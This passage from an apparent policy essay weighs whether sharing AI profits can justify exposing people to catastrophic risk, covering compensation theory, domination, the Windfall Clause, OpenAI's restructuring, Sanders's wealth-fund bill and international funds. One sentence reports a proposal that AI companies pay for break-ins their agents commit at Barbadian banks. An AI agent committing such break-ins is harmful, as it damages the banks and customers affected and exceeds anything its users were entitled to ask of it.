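Hayenhjelm also points out that poverty makes the "no worse off" test dangerous. If any overall improvement made up for a wrong, people could justify doing almost anything to someone poor enough by paying for their food, shelter and schooling. Jones's formula, which lets poorer people accept more risk, has a similar implication.

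Defenders of sharing can answer that every theory considered so far allows some exposure without consent, so the lack of consent alone can't condemn AI. A share can also help make the terms fair without being a purchase. Hayenhjelm accepts this role for payment. If a whole society has agreed to build a nuclear plant, it can compensate the people who live beside it for their extra risk. Payment can also turn an offer people would refuse into one they would accept. But the society has already agreed to the plant, and people who receive an offer can still refuse it, whereas the girl can refuse the money but can't refuse the danger.

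Sharing the benefits may also fail to mitigate the wrong of exposing people to risk. Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can repair a wrong if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat it. A developer that hands out money while it trains its next, more dangerous model expresses neither. The money may leave people better off, but it looks more like a cost of continuing to endanger them than an apology.

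### Shares that pay only if things go well

A share of future profits is worth nothing to the victims of a catastrophe, because the profits would disappear with the company. In Bostrom and colleagues' argument, the girl exposed to the risk receives her share only "if things turn out well".

No scheme could compensate people after human extinction. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, a share of the benefits that pays out in the other 95 per cent of cases still improves each person's prospects, and people can judge beforehand whether the improvement is large enough to justify the risk.

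That reply doesn't work for a disaster that people survive. After an engineered pandemic, orphans and disabled survivors would need money badly, but their shares would be in a company that lawsuits had probably ruined. Developers would have to promise them something else, such as insurance that paid out because of the disaster. A share would, however, protect people well against economic upheaval, which is the protection Chen's households wanted. If AI worked as intended and wages collapsed, profits would be high just when people needed the money.

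Sharing only the profits also has a mixed effect on how careful a developer is. In the earlier illustration, a developer that could gain 0.5 trillion dollars and lose at most 1 trillion broke even at a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it had promised half its gain to the public, it would break even at 20 per cent, so it would turn down some gambles it would otherwise take. But it would also have less to protect, so it would pay at most 12.5 billion dollars, instead of 15 billion, for a safety measure that cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

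### The developer still decides

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it reveals the imposer's power over them. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that an enslaved man is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he likes, since the master could change his mind at any time. In one of their cases, employers sent janitors in San Francisco to clean offices without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had been there.

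Maheshwari and Nyholm find three features in such cases. One side has more power than the other, the weaker side depends on the stronger and can't easily leave, and the weaker side has no control over how the stronger uses its power. The girl's relationship with the developers has all three, and she can't quit, whereas a janitor could, though with great hardship.

Maheshwari and Nyholm note that compensation doesn't necessarily end domination, and that a janitor's wages don't cancel her complaint. A large share of the benefits might make the domination worse. If AI took over most paid work and people lived on money from the developers, they would have good reason to keep quiet about the risks of the next model. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe dominated people ingratiating themselves with those who could harm them. They would add a condition to Hansson's rule that the system of risks must not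 involve domination. To prevent it, they propose giving the people at risk a part in the decision and ways to contest it, along with institutions that check the powerful.

This objection may also rule out driving or throwing a frisbee in a park, since both put strangers at risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination always counts against a risk but that the benefits can outweigh it in everyday cases. They don't give a rule for identifying those cases, and a developer could say that curing diseases outweighs domination too. The frisbee case differs, though, because a player's power over a passer-by is slight and lasts a few seconds.

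A better reply to the objection is that a share of the benefits can include some power over the developer. A public fund with voting shares could influence a company's decisions, though it would need a lot of them, and at Anthropic the founders could still outvote it. A legal right to the money would stop a developer from withdrawing it at will, but would not limit the risks the developer took. Sharing the benefits therefore answers the objection only if it also gives people some control over the risk.

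### Payment as a bribe

People sometimes resent an offer of money for accepting a danger, even if it would leave them better off. In the 1990s, when Switzerland was looking for somewhere to bury radioactive waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of possible host communities whether they would accept a repository there. They then asked again, adding an offer of compensation to every resident, which went as high as 8,700 dollars a person each year. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the results of their 1997 paper:

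| Survey | Support without payment | Support with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 residents | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 residents | 41.0% | 27.4% |

In the larger survey, about 155 people would have accepted the repository without payment, but only 75 would accept it for money. The size of the offer made no difference, which suggests that residents were not just holding out for more. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this effect crowding-out: a payment can weaken a motive such as civic duty. The offer may have led people to consider whether the price was right instead of what they owed their country. The offer was hypothetical, but voters in central Switzerland later rejected the planned site in two referendums. The federal government then abolished the cantons' right to veto a repository, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*.

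Later studies have had mixed results. In *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), Simora, Frondel and Vance found in a large randomised experiment in Germany that payments to the community had no effect on people's acceptance of new power lines and payments to individuals reduced it. Michael Hankinson and a co-author showed nearly 600 Bostonians pictures of new housing in their neighbourhoods. Compensation increased support for housing at market prices but not for affordable housing, so its effect may depend on whether people see a project as a business or as a public good. In *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (2022), Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in another randomised experiment that economic incentives made people more willing to accept the disadvantages of nuclear power as well as its advantages.

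The Swiss don't seem to object to every payment. *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (gfs.bern, 2024) describes a survey in which 71 per cent of people nationally, and 64 per cent in the region now under consideration, thought the host region should get a reward if it was not excessive. Nagra, the organisation planning the repository, commissioned the survey, and people who approve of a reward would not necessarily change their vote because of it. But people may be happy to reward a region for taking on a burden and still resent an attempt to buy its agreement.

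A share of AI's gains could avoid looking like a bribe if it went to everyone, including people who opposed the technology, and if a law set the amount instead of a company seeking approval. None of these studies covered AI or a danger to the whole world, and most of the people in them were far richer than the farmer. The studies also measured whether people accept a risk, which is different from whether it is fair to impose it, because people may refuse a fair offer out of pride or accept a terrible one out of desperation.

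### How large a share?

If sharing only mitigates a wrong, there is no minimum. Any real benefit helps a little, and a larger one helps more.

If sharing is necessary, the amount depends on which of Bostrom and colleagues' phrases we adopt. "Some share" could be very small. They think the most important thing, once AI has made the world extremely rich, is that the share isn't zero, because even 0.1 per cent of a vast economy could transform poor people's lives. A "commensurate portion" should at least keep people from being net losers. If p is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone and L is a person's loss, a share that pays only on success must be worth at least

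p × L ÷ (1 − p)

The next table assumes that each person counts their own death as a loss of $1 million. That figure is invented and is a tenth of the American value of a statistical life.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share each person needs if things go well | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $10,100 | $81 trillion |
| 5% | $52,600 | $421 trillion |
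| 10% | $111,000 | $889 trillion |

If the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI split the companies' entire value of 2.35 trillion dollars equally among everyone in the world, each person would get just under 300 dollars, enough to make up for a risk of about 1 in 3,400. Cheaper goods and better medicine would count towards the share too, but the farmer might not get much of either.

The larger sums are possible only if AI makes the world economy grow enormously. Bostrom and colleagues imagine using 5 per cent of world output to pay everybody 40,000 dollars a year, so two years of payments would exceed the 52,600 dollars in the table. For that, output would have to be 50 to 75 times what it was in 2017, when 5 per cent of it would have come to about 530 dollars a person.

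The table also treats every dollar as equally valuable, so it understates how much money people would need to accept high risks. For Jones's average American with a risk aversion of 2, no amount of money alone would justify the 10 per cent risk in the last row.

If sharing the benefits can justify the risk, people must receive more than the sums in the table, which would only compensate them for the danger and leave them no better off. Keating's standard would require the terms that do the most for whoever fares worst. For anyone who accepts the domination objection, no sum is enough by itself, and people offered the 111,000 dollars would also need a say in whether to run a 10 per cent risk at all.

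## What have companies and governments offered to share?

No current proposal would pay everyone in the world anything like the sums in that table. The most generous, a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders, would set aside company shares worth about $20,000 for each American and nothing for anyone else. Companies have offered less, and OpenAI has dropped a rule that might eventually have shared far more.

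### A pledge made before the profits exist

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would sign before they had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The threshold depends on the size of the world economy, and the share given away rises in steps, like an income tax. The paper's example is a company that earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion.

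| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away | Payment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 (profit too small) |

The company would pay 488 billion dollars, a little under a tenth of its profit. That is 61 dollars for each of eight billion people. If each person again counts their own death as a loss of 1 million dollars, a year's payment would make up for a risk of death of about 1 in 16,000.

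If Nvidia repeated its latest quarterly profit for a year, it would earn about 261 billion dollars, enough to reach the lowest band that requires a payment. That band starts at 0.1% of world output, which is now roughly 120 trillion dollars, so Nvidia would be 141 billion over the threshold. At the band's 1% rate, it would owe 1.4 billion if it had signed. No leading AI company appears to have signed.

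O'Keefe and colleagues thought signing the pledge would be cheap because the profits were so unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them by 2060, they estimated the expected cost in 2019 at about 650 million dollars, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost also helps under American law, because courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the pledge to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and eventually brought him more than 5 billion dollars.

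That argument is weaker now. Investors value two developers at more than a trillion dollars each because they think very large profits are quite likely, which raises the expected cost of the promise.

Critics say that governments should tax such profits instead and let elected politicians decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, and would reduce a company's pledge if its taxes and pledge together became too heavy. They defend the pledge because it needs only the companies' agreement, not a political majority, and because it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't do. The lack of signatures suggests that this agreement is hard to get. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting. For example, a company that spent all its income on training its next model would report little profit and owe nothing.

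### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

OpenAI once had a similar promise in its structure. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only up to a cap, which for the earliest was 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive whatever was left. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely valuable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes co-founder Greg Brockman's belief that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company".

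OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had promised 40 billion dollars, and half of it depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about 130 billion dollars. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

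A simplified example, with invented figures, shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion.

| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
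| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

Ordinary stock is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse if AI transforms the economy. In that second case, many people might lose their wages and need a share most.

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That could restore some of what it gave up, but OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity", and Mowshowitz doubts that the company will honour the warrant. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz thought a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI's chair, Taylor, defends the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that it gives the nonprofit "a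 direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A quarter of a well-funded company could also be worth more than everything above a cap that the company never reaches.

The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation has risen a lot since then, so the stake is probably worth more now, though later share issues will have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

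The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. It granted about 41 million dollars in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its holdings. According to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, the Foundation has approved another 1 billion dollars in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. A young charity can't sensibly spend billions in its first months, and selling shares in a private company takes time, but nobody outside the Foundation has a right to any of the money.

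The Foundation also has formal power over the risks OpenAI creates, because it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But at the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's board members also became directors of the company, so mostly the same people control the public's share and the business.

### Shares for the American public

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no investments. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI acknowledged that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and doesn't commit the company to anything.

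President Trump took up the idea in June, telling reporters that a public stake would be "almost" a partnership with the American public and would "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). Companies would donate the shares, which industry estimates put at between 1 and 5 per cent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). The government already holds stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism exists for this plan, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

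By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, under a plan for the other leading American developers to do the same. The stake was worth 42.6 billion dollars at the time, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), and would be worth 62.5 billion at November's valuation. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In October *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. OpenAI and the government have not announced an agreement.

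Sanders's bill would compel the companies to take part. Its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out a one-time tax of 50 per cent of a company's shares, payable in shares within 90 days. The tax would apply to any company with at least 200 million dollars a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part. Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value, in cash to Americans and in spending on needs such as health care and housing.

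*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in all. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth $2.35 trillion, so most of the fund would come from other companies, presumably chip designers and cloud businesses. The next table divides the different stakes among 340 million Americans.

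| Public stake | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

The bill would also give the public a vote through a seven-member commission, which would use the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. No more than four members could come from one party, and one would be an expert in AI safety. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied. The tax would take the same proportion of every kind of share, so if the founders' special shares kept their votes after the transfer, the Anthropic founders would go from holding 50.1 per cent of the votes to about 25 per cent. No other scheme here would give the public a say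 over the risks developers take, which is needed to answer the domination objection.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it.

Sanders's summary overstates Anthropic's position by citing it as another supporter of public wealth funds. Anthropic had listed such funds among ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but added that the ideas didn't necessarily represent its own position. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since gone a little further. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income from taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Another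 option is to give everyone an investment account.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties each measure to a level of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, the government would expand existing investment accounts and let them hold stakes in AI companies, which they can't do now. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. The policy considers basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic says it is willing to help pay for these policies, and has so far committed 350 million dollars to research and a fellowship programme. But if unemployment stayed low, people could live with a serious risk of catastrophe for years and receive nothing.

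### The comparison with Alaska

Supporters of these funds often point to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It holds more than $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would pay each American about the same, but the two funds differ greatly in size and in what they own.

Alaska's fund holds roughly 120,000 dollars for each of the state's approximately 740,000 people, nearly six times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American. Alaska's 2025 dividend cost less than 1 per cent of its fund, while Sanders's fund would have to pay out 5 per cent every year. Young AI companies rarely pay dividends. If the commission raised the money by selling a twentieth of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years, and it would lose much of its voting power. Dividends from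 profitable companies such as Nvidia would slow the decline.

Alaska's fund also spreads its money across financial markets, so Alaskans wouldn't lose much if a single industry collapsed. A fund that held only AI shares would rise and fall with the AI industry. OpenAI's version is closer to Alaska's because it would also invest in the wider economy.

The money would also come from a different source. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenue. Alaska was selling oil that belonged to the state, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Cameron calls the comparison an attempt to fit "a square peg into a round hole". Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This is a reasonable argument for sharing the profits,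 but Americans contributed only part of that knowledge, so it doesn't explain why only they should receive the money.

### What Americans told pollsters

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked Americans about a law that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 69 per cent supported the law when the question mentioned only "a Senator", and 64 per cent did when it named Sanders. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans supported the law when Sanders was not named. When he was, 48 per cent of Republicans supported it.

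Support for taking half of an industry is remarkably high, but it looks soft. Only 21 per cent supported the law strongly, and the question had no "not sure" option, so people who had never thought about it had to choose a side. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several, including the effect on owners' property rights and the loss of future investment.

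People also seem to care more about sharing the money than about owning the companies. JUST Capital, which surveys Americans about business, found that 65 per cent wanted everyone to benefit directly from the wealth AI companies generate. In nearly every group, the most popular method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though the youngest adults preferred options such as public ownership.

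In the Verasight survey, 81 per cent of Americans supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk, more than supported the shares.

### A government with shares to protect

A government that owns part of an industry has a reason to regulate it lightly. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's plan would give the state major control over the companies and an incentive to make sure they never fail. If Sanders's fund existed and a new safety rule reduced AI share prices by 10 per cent, the fund would lose 700 billion dollars, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about 100 dollars. If the rule also cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe from 1 to 0.9 per cent, that would be worth 1,000 dollars to someone who valued their life at 1 million. The rule would be well worth the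 lost income, but voters would notice only the smaller payment.

Even a small stake can create a conflict of interest. When the July talks became public, the government had recently asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of a new model to partners it approved. A company that offers shares to a government that decides when it may release its products could gain favorable decisions as well as goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Some industry leaders also hope that a public stake would improve AI's image, according to Axios. People who resent being paid to accept a danger, as the Swiss residents seemed to, might see the offer of a stake as a bribe.

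Supporters can reply that governments already have a financial interest in AI companies through tax revenue and pension savings, and that the public would bear the losses from a catastrophe whether or not it owned shares, so giving it part of the gains wouldn't make it a worse judge of the risk. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in companies for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook. Sanders's bill would require the commission to promote public safety and forbid it to use the fund's money for bailouts.

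These safeguards would help, but Congress could still bail out the companies with other money, and the commission would have to protect the fund's solvency as well as the public. If the fund held only a small stake without votes and a separate regulator decided which models were safe, the government would have less reason to be lenient, but the public would have less power over the companies. A state with half the votes in every leading AI company could also misuse that power, a danger that Amodei's essay treats as serious in its own right.

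The shares might also turn out to be worth little. Sanders's office promises that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but Americans who had come to rely on 1,000 dollars a year would lose that income. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, an essay on the July talks, argues that either the promised success is hype and the stake is worth little, or AI succeeds and does far more damage than 5 per cent of the companies could cover. A more diversified fund would lose less if AI shares fell, and a larger stake would cover more of the damage.

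Some policies would change who earns money from AI before any profits need redistributing. Amodei, for example, proposes tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes an interest in giving workers more control over how employers use AI. Acting early has an advantage because the owners in Chen's example could resist a tax more easily after the leap. But the same reasoning supports Sanders's tax, which would transfer the shares before most of the gains arrived. Keeping people in work wouldn't help those who can't work, and if AI became better than people at nearly every job, employers would need ever larger incentives to keep their staff.

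A tax on half of a company's shares would probably reduce investment too. A company with $199 million in AI sales would keep all its shares, and one with $200 million would lose half, so some companies would deliberately keep their sales below the threshold. Someone worried about catastrophe might welcome less investment in frontier AI, but the tax would be a crude way to slow the most dangerous models, because it would fall as heavily on a maker of warehouse robots as on a company building those models.

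### The terms side by side

| Scheme | Who gets the money | When | Must anyone pay? | Does it depend on the companies' success? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | People worldwide | When a company's yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output | Only companies that sign | Yes, on extreme success | Lost jobs and inequality |
| OpenAI's former cap | The nonprofit | After investors had earned the maximum | Yes, until OpenAI removed it | Yes, on extreme success | Sharing very large gains |
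| OpenAI Foundation | Groups the Foundation chooses | Now | No, it decides what to give | Yes | Making AI benefit everyone |
| Donated 5% stake | Americans | After a deal, and probably a new law | No | Yes | Sharing the growth |
| Sanders's bill | Americans | Every year, if it becomes law | Yes, if it becomes law | Yes | Concentrated wealth, lost jobs and AI's use of shared knowledge |
| Amodei's and Anthropic's proposals | Mainly workers who lose income | When unemployment is high | Only if governments pass laws | Partly, through taxes | Lost jobs |
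| Alaska's fund | Alaskans | Every year | Yes, but the amount varies | Only slightly | Sharing oil wealth |

Hardly any of these schemes were meant as payment for bearing a risk. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest. Their four main reasons concern jobs, inequality, social stability and good norms, but they add in their conclusion that a few companies should not keep the windfall when humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but he justifies the fund by pointing to concentrated wealth and AI companies' use of human knowledge.

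These motives affect the terms. A scheme to replace lost wages can reasonably wait until people lose them. Payment for bearing a risk would begin when developers built a dangerous system, and the amount would rise with the danger. Sanders's fund would start early, but its payments would follow share prices. If those rose because developers were testing less and releasing faster, Americans would receive more money as the danger grew.

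## What is owed to countries that take no part in building AI?

Barbados has about 280,000 people and no company that builds frontier AI. If somebody abroad used an AI model to design a virus, Barbadians could catch it like anyone else, but their government could not have made the model's developer more careful. Sanders's fund would pay them nothing, because it is for Americans. Most countries are in the same position. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) named the United States and China as the main countries with frontier developers, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

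On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed, when an interviewer asked, that AI companies should pay for break-ins their agents commit at Barbadian banks, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut out a company's models during a crisis. She wants the switch to be "a condition of the sale". The switch would protect Barbadians from products they use themselves, but not from a virus that somebody designed with a model in another country.

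### Aid, a bargain or a debt?

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for sharing AI's benefits across borders into three groups. The first is to speed up growth in poor countries. The second is to enable those countries to develop and regulate the technology themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The third concerns the leading AI states, which may share the technology to win allies, sell their companies' products or persuade other governments to follow safety rules.

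None of these reasons is that developers have endangered the recipients, which is why Bostrom and colleagues said the girl in Azerbaijan should get a share. A donor can cut aid when money is short, and a government that shares technology to win allies can stop once it has won them. Someone who owes people for endangering them still owes them in both cases, and owes more as the danger grows.

A bargain is useful because both sides want to keep it. Dennis and colleagues compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. An AI version would give countries access to the technology if they followed safety standards and helped to stop dangerous models from spreading. But a country with little to offer would get little, even though its people faced the same danger. The stronger side could also threaten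 to withdraw access. A country that ran its hospitals on foreign AI would be worse off if the supplier withdrew it than if the hospitals had never relied on it.

### Computing power, access or money

The designs differ in what the recipients get. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of the economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety", so a scheme that handed out dangerous models would not qualify, however equally it did so. Dennis and colleagues compare three things that countries or companies could share.

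| What they share | Who gains first | How to limit the danger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Local AI developers | Rent it out over the internet, so that the provider can check how people use it and withdraw it | It is of little use without engineers, data and electricity |
| Access to AI systems | People and firms already online | Keep the model on the developer's servers | Cost, poor connections and weak performance in many languages |
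| Money | Whoever receives the payments | Few controls needed | Donors break promises, and nobody has agreed who should get what |

Governments could run a shared pool of computing power, much as European countries jointly run the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise rented capacity. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Chips would not do much without researchers to use them, and Dennis and colleagues report that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

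Sharing access means making existing systems cheaper or better suited to local needs. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT account cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

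For farmers who live far from markets and clinics, the first obstacle to using AI is internet access, not price. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47 per cent of urban residents had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. Even free access to the best AI model would not directly reach most rural people there.

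Money is the most flexible of the three, because people can spend it on a clinic or a road if they need that more than AI. Companies could pay it directly, as under the Windfall Clause, or rich countries could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. A worldwide version of the national funds could also hold shares in AI companies on behalf of several countries and pay dividends across borders. Its payments would tend to rise if AI took over more paid work, which is when poorer countries would lose the advantage of low wages.

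Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only 5 of 31 exceeded it. Dennis and colleagues also leave open whether to give the same amount to each country, the same amount to each person, or more to the poorest. If a fund of 100 billion dollars paid the same sum to each of the UN's 193 member states, that would come to about 1,850 dollars per person in Barbados and little more than 2 dollars per person in Nigeria. If it paid the same sum to each person in the world, everyone would get 12.50 dollars.

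If people have a claim because AI puts them at risk, equal payments per person are the natural starting point, since a Nigerian's life is as much at stake as a Barbadian's. There is a case for paying more where hospitals and governments are weak, because a disaster that civilisation survived would probably kill a larger share of the people there.

### The United Nations fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) describes the fund as a way for the West to avoid repeating its mistakes on climate change. Governments then asked the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, to suggest only voluntary ways to pay for such work.

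The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a fund of 1 to 3 billion dollars for the countries least able to use AI. These countries have unreliable electricity, little computing power and few trained people, and usually have no national plan for AI. Over two to four years, the fund would pay for a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In the report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that existing promises leave gaps. African leaders announced a 60-billion-dollar fund in 2025, but even if it covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

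Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms could add between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions, or 100 to 500 million dollars per trillion. The proposal cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than 2.5 billion dollars for global health since 2006. The comparison is weaker than it looks because governments required passengers to pay that charge, while the platforms' contributions would be voluntary.

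More than a year later, the fund doesn't exist. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News, 2026). The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the delivery of his report, and marks it completed. The fund was still a proposal at Bridgetown, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

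Smaller projects have moved faster. In July, centres from 19 countries and organisations formed a UN-backed network in Geneva to develop training and share computing resources and data, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). In October, the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency began work in the first five countries of a joint AI programme (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026).

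Even if fully funded at 3 billion dollars, the fund would be small compared with the gains from AI. Nvidia earns that much in about four days at its latest rate of profit. Divided among the more than one billion people in the least developed countries, the fund would come to less than 3 dollars each. For someone who values their own life at 1 million dollars, that would compensate for a risk of death of less than 1 in 300,000. Guterres didn't propose the fund as compensation for risk, and helping a country to test and regulate AI may be worth more to its people than 3 dollars in cash. But the fund would not come close to compensating them for a 1 per cent risk.

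### Vaccines in return for viruses

By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had been supplying them free, and foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that most Indonesians would never get. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on new terms for sharing flu viruses. Companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories now pay a total of $28 million a year, and manufacturers that receive samples promise a share of their products or other help in a pandemic.

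The Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other germs. WHO member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to let the WHO have 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production, offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, and make yearly payments.

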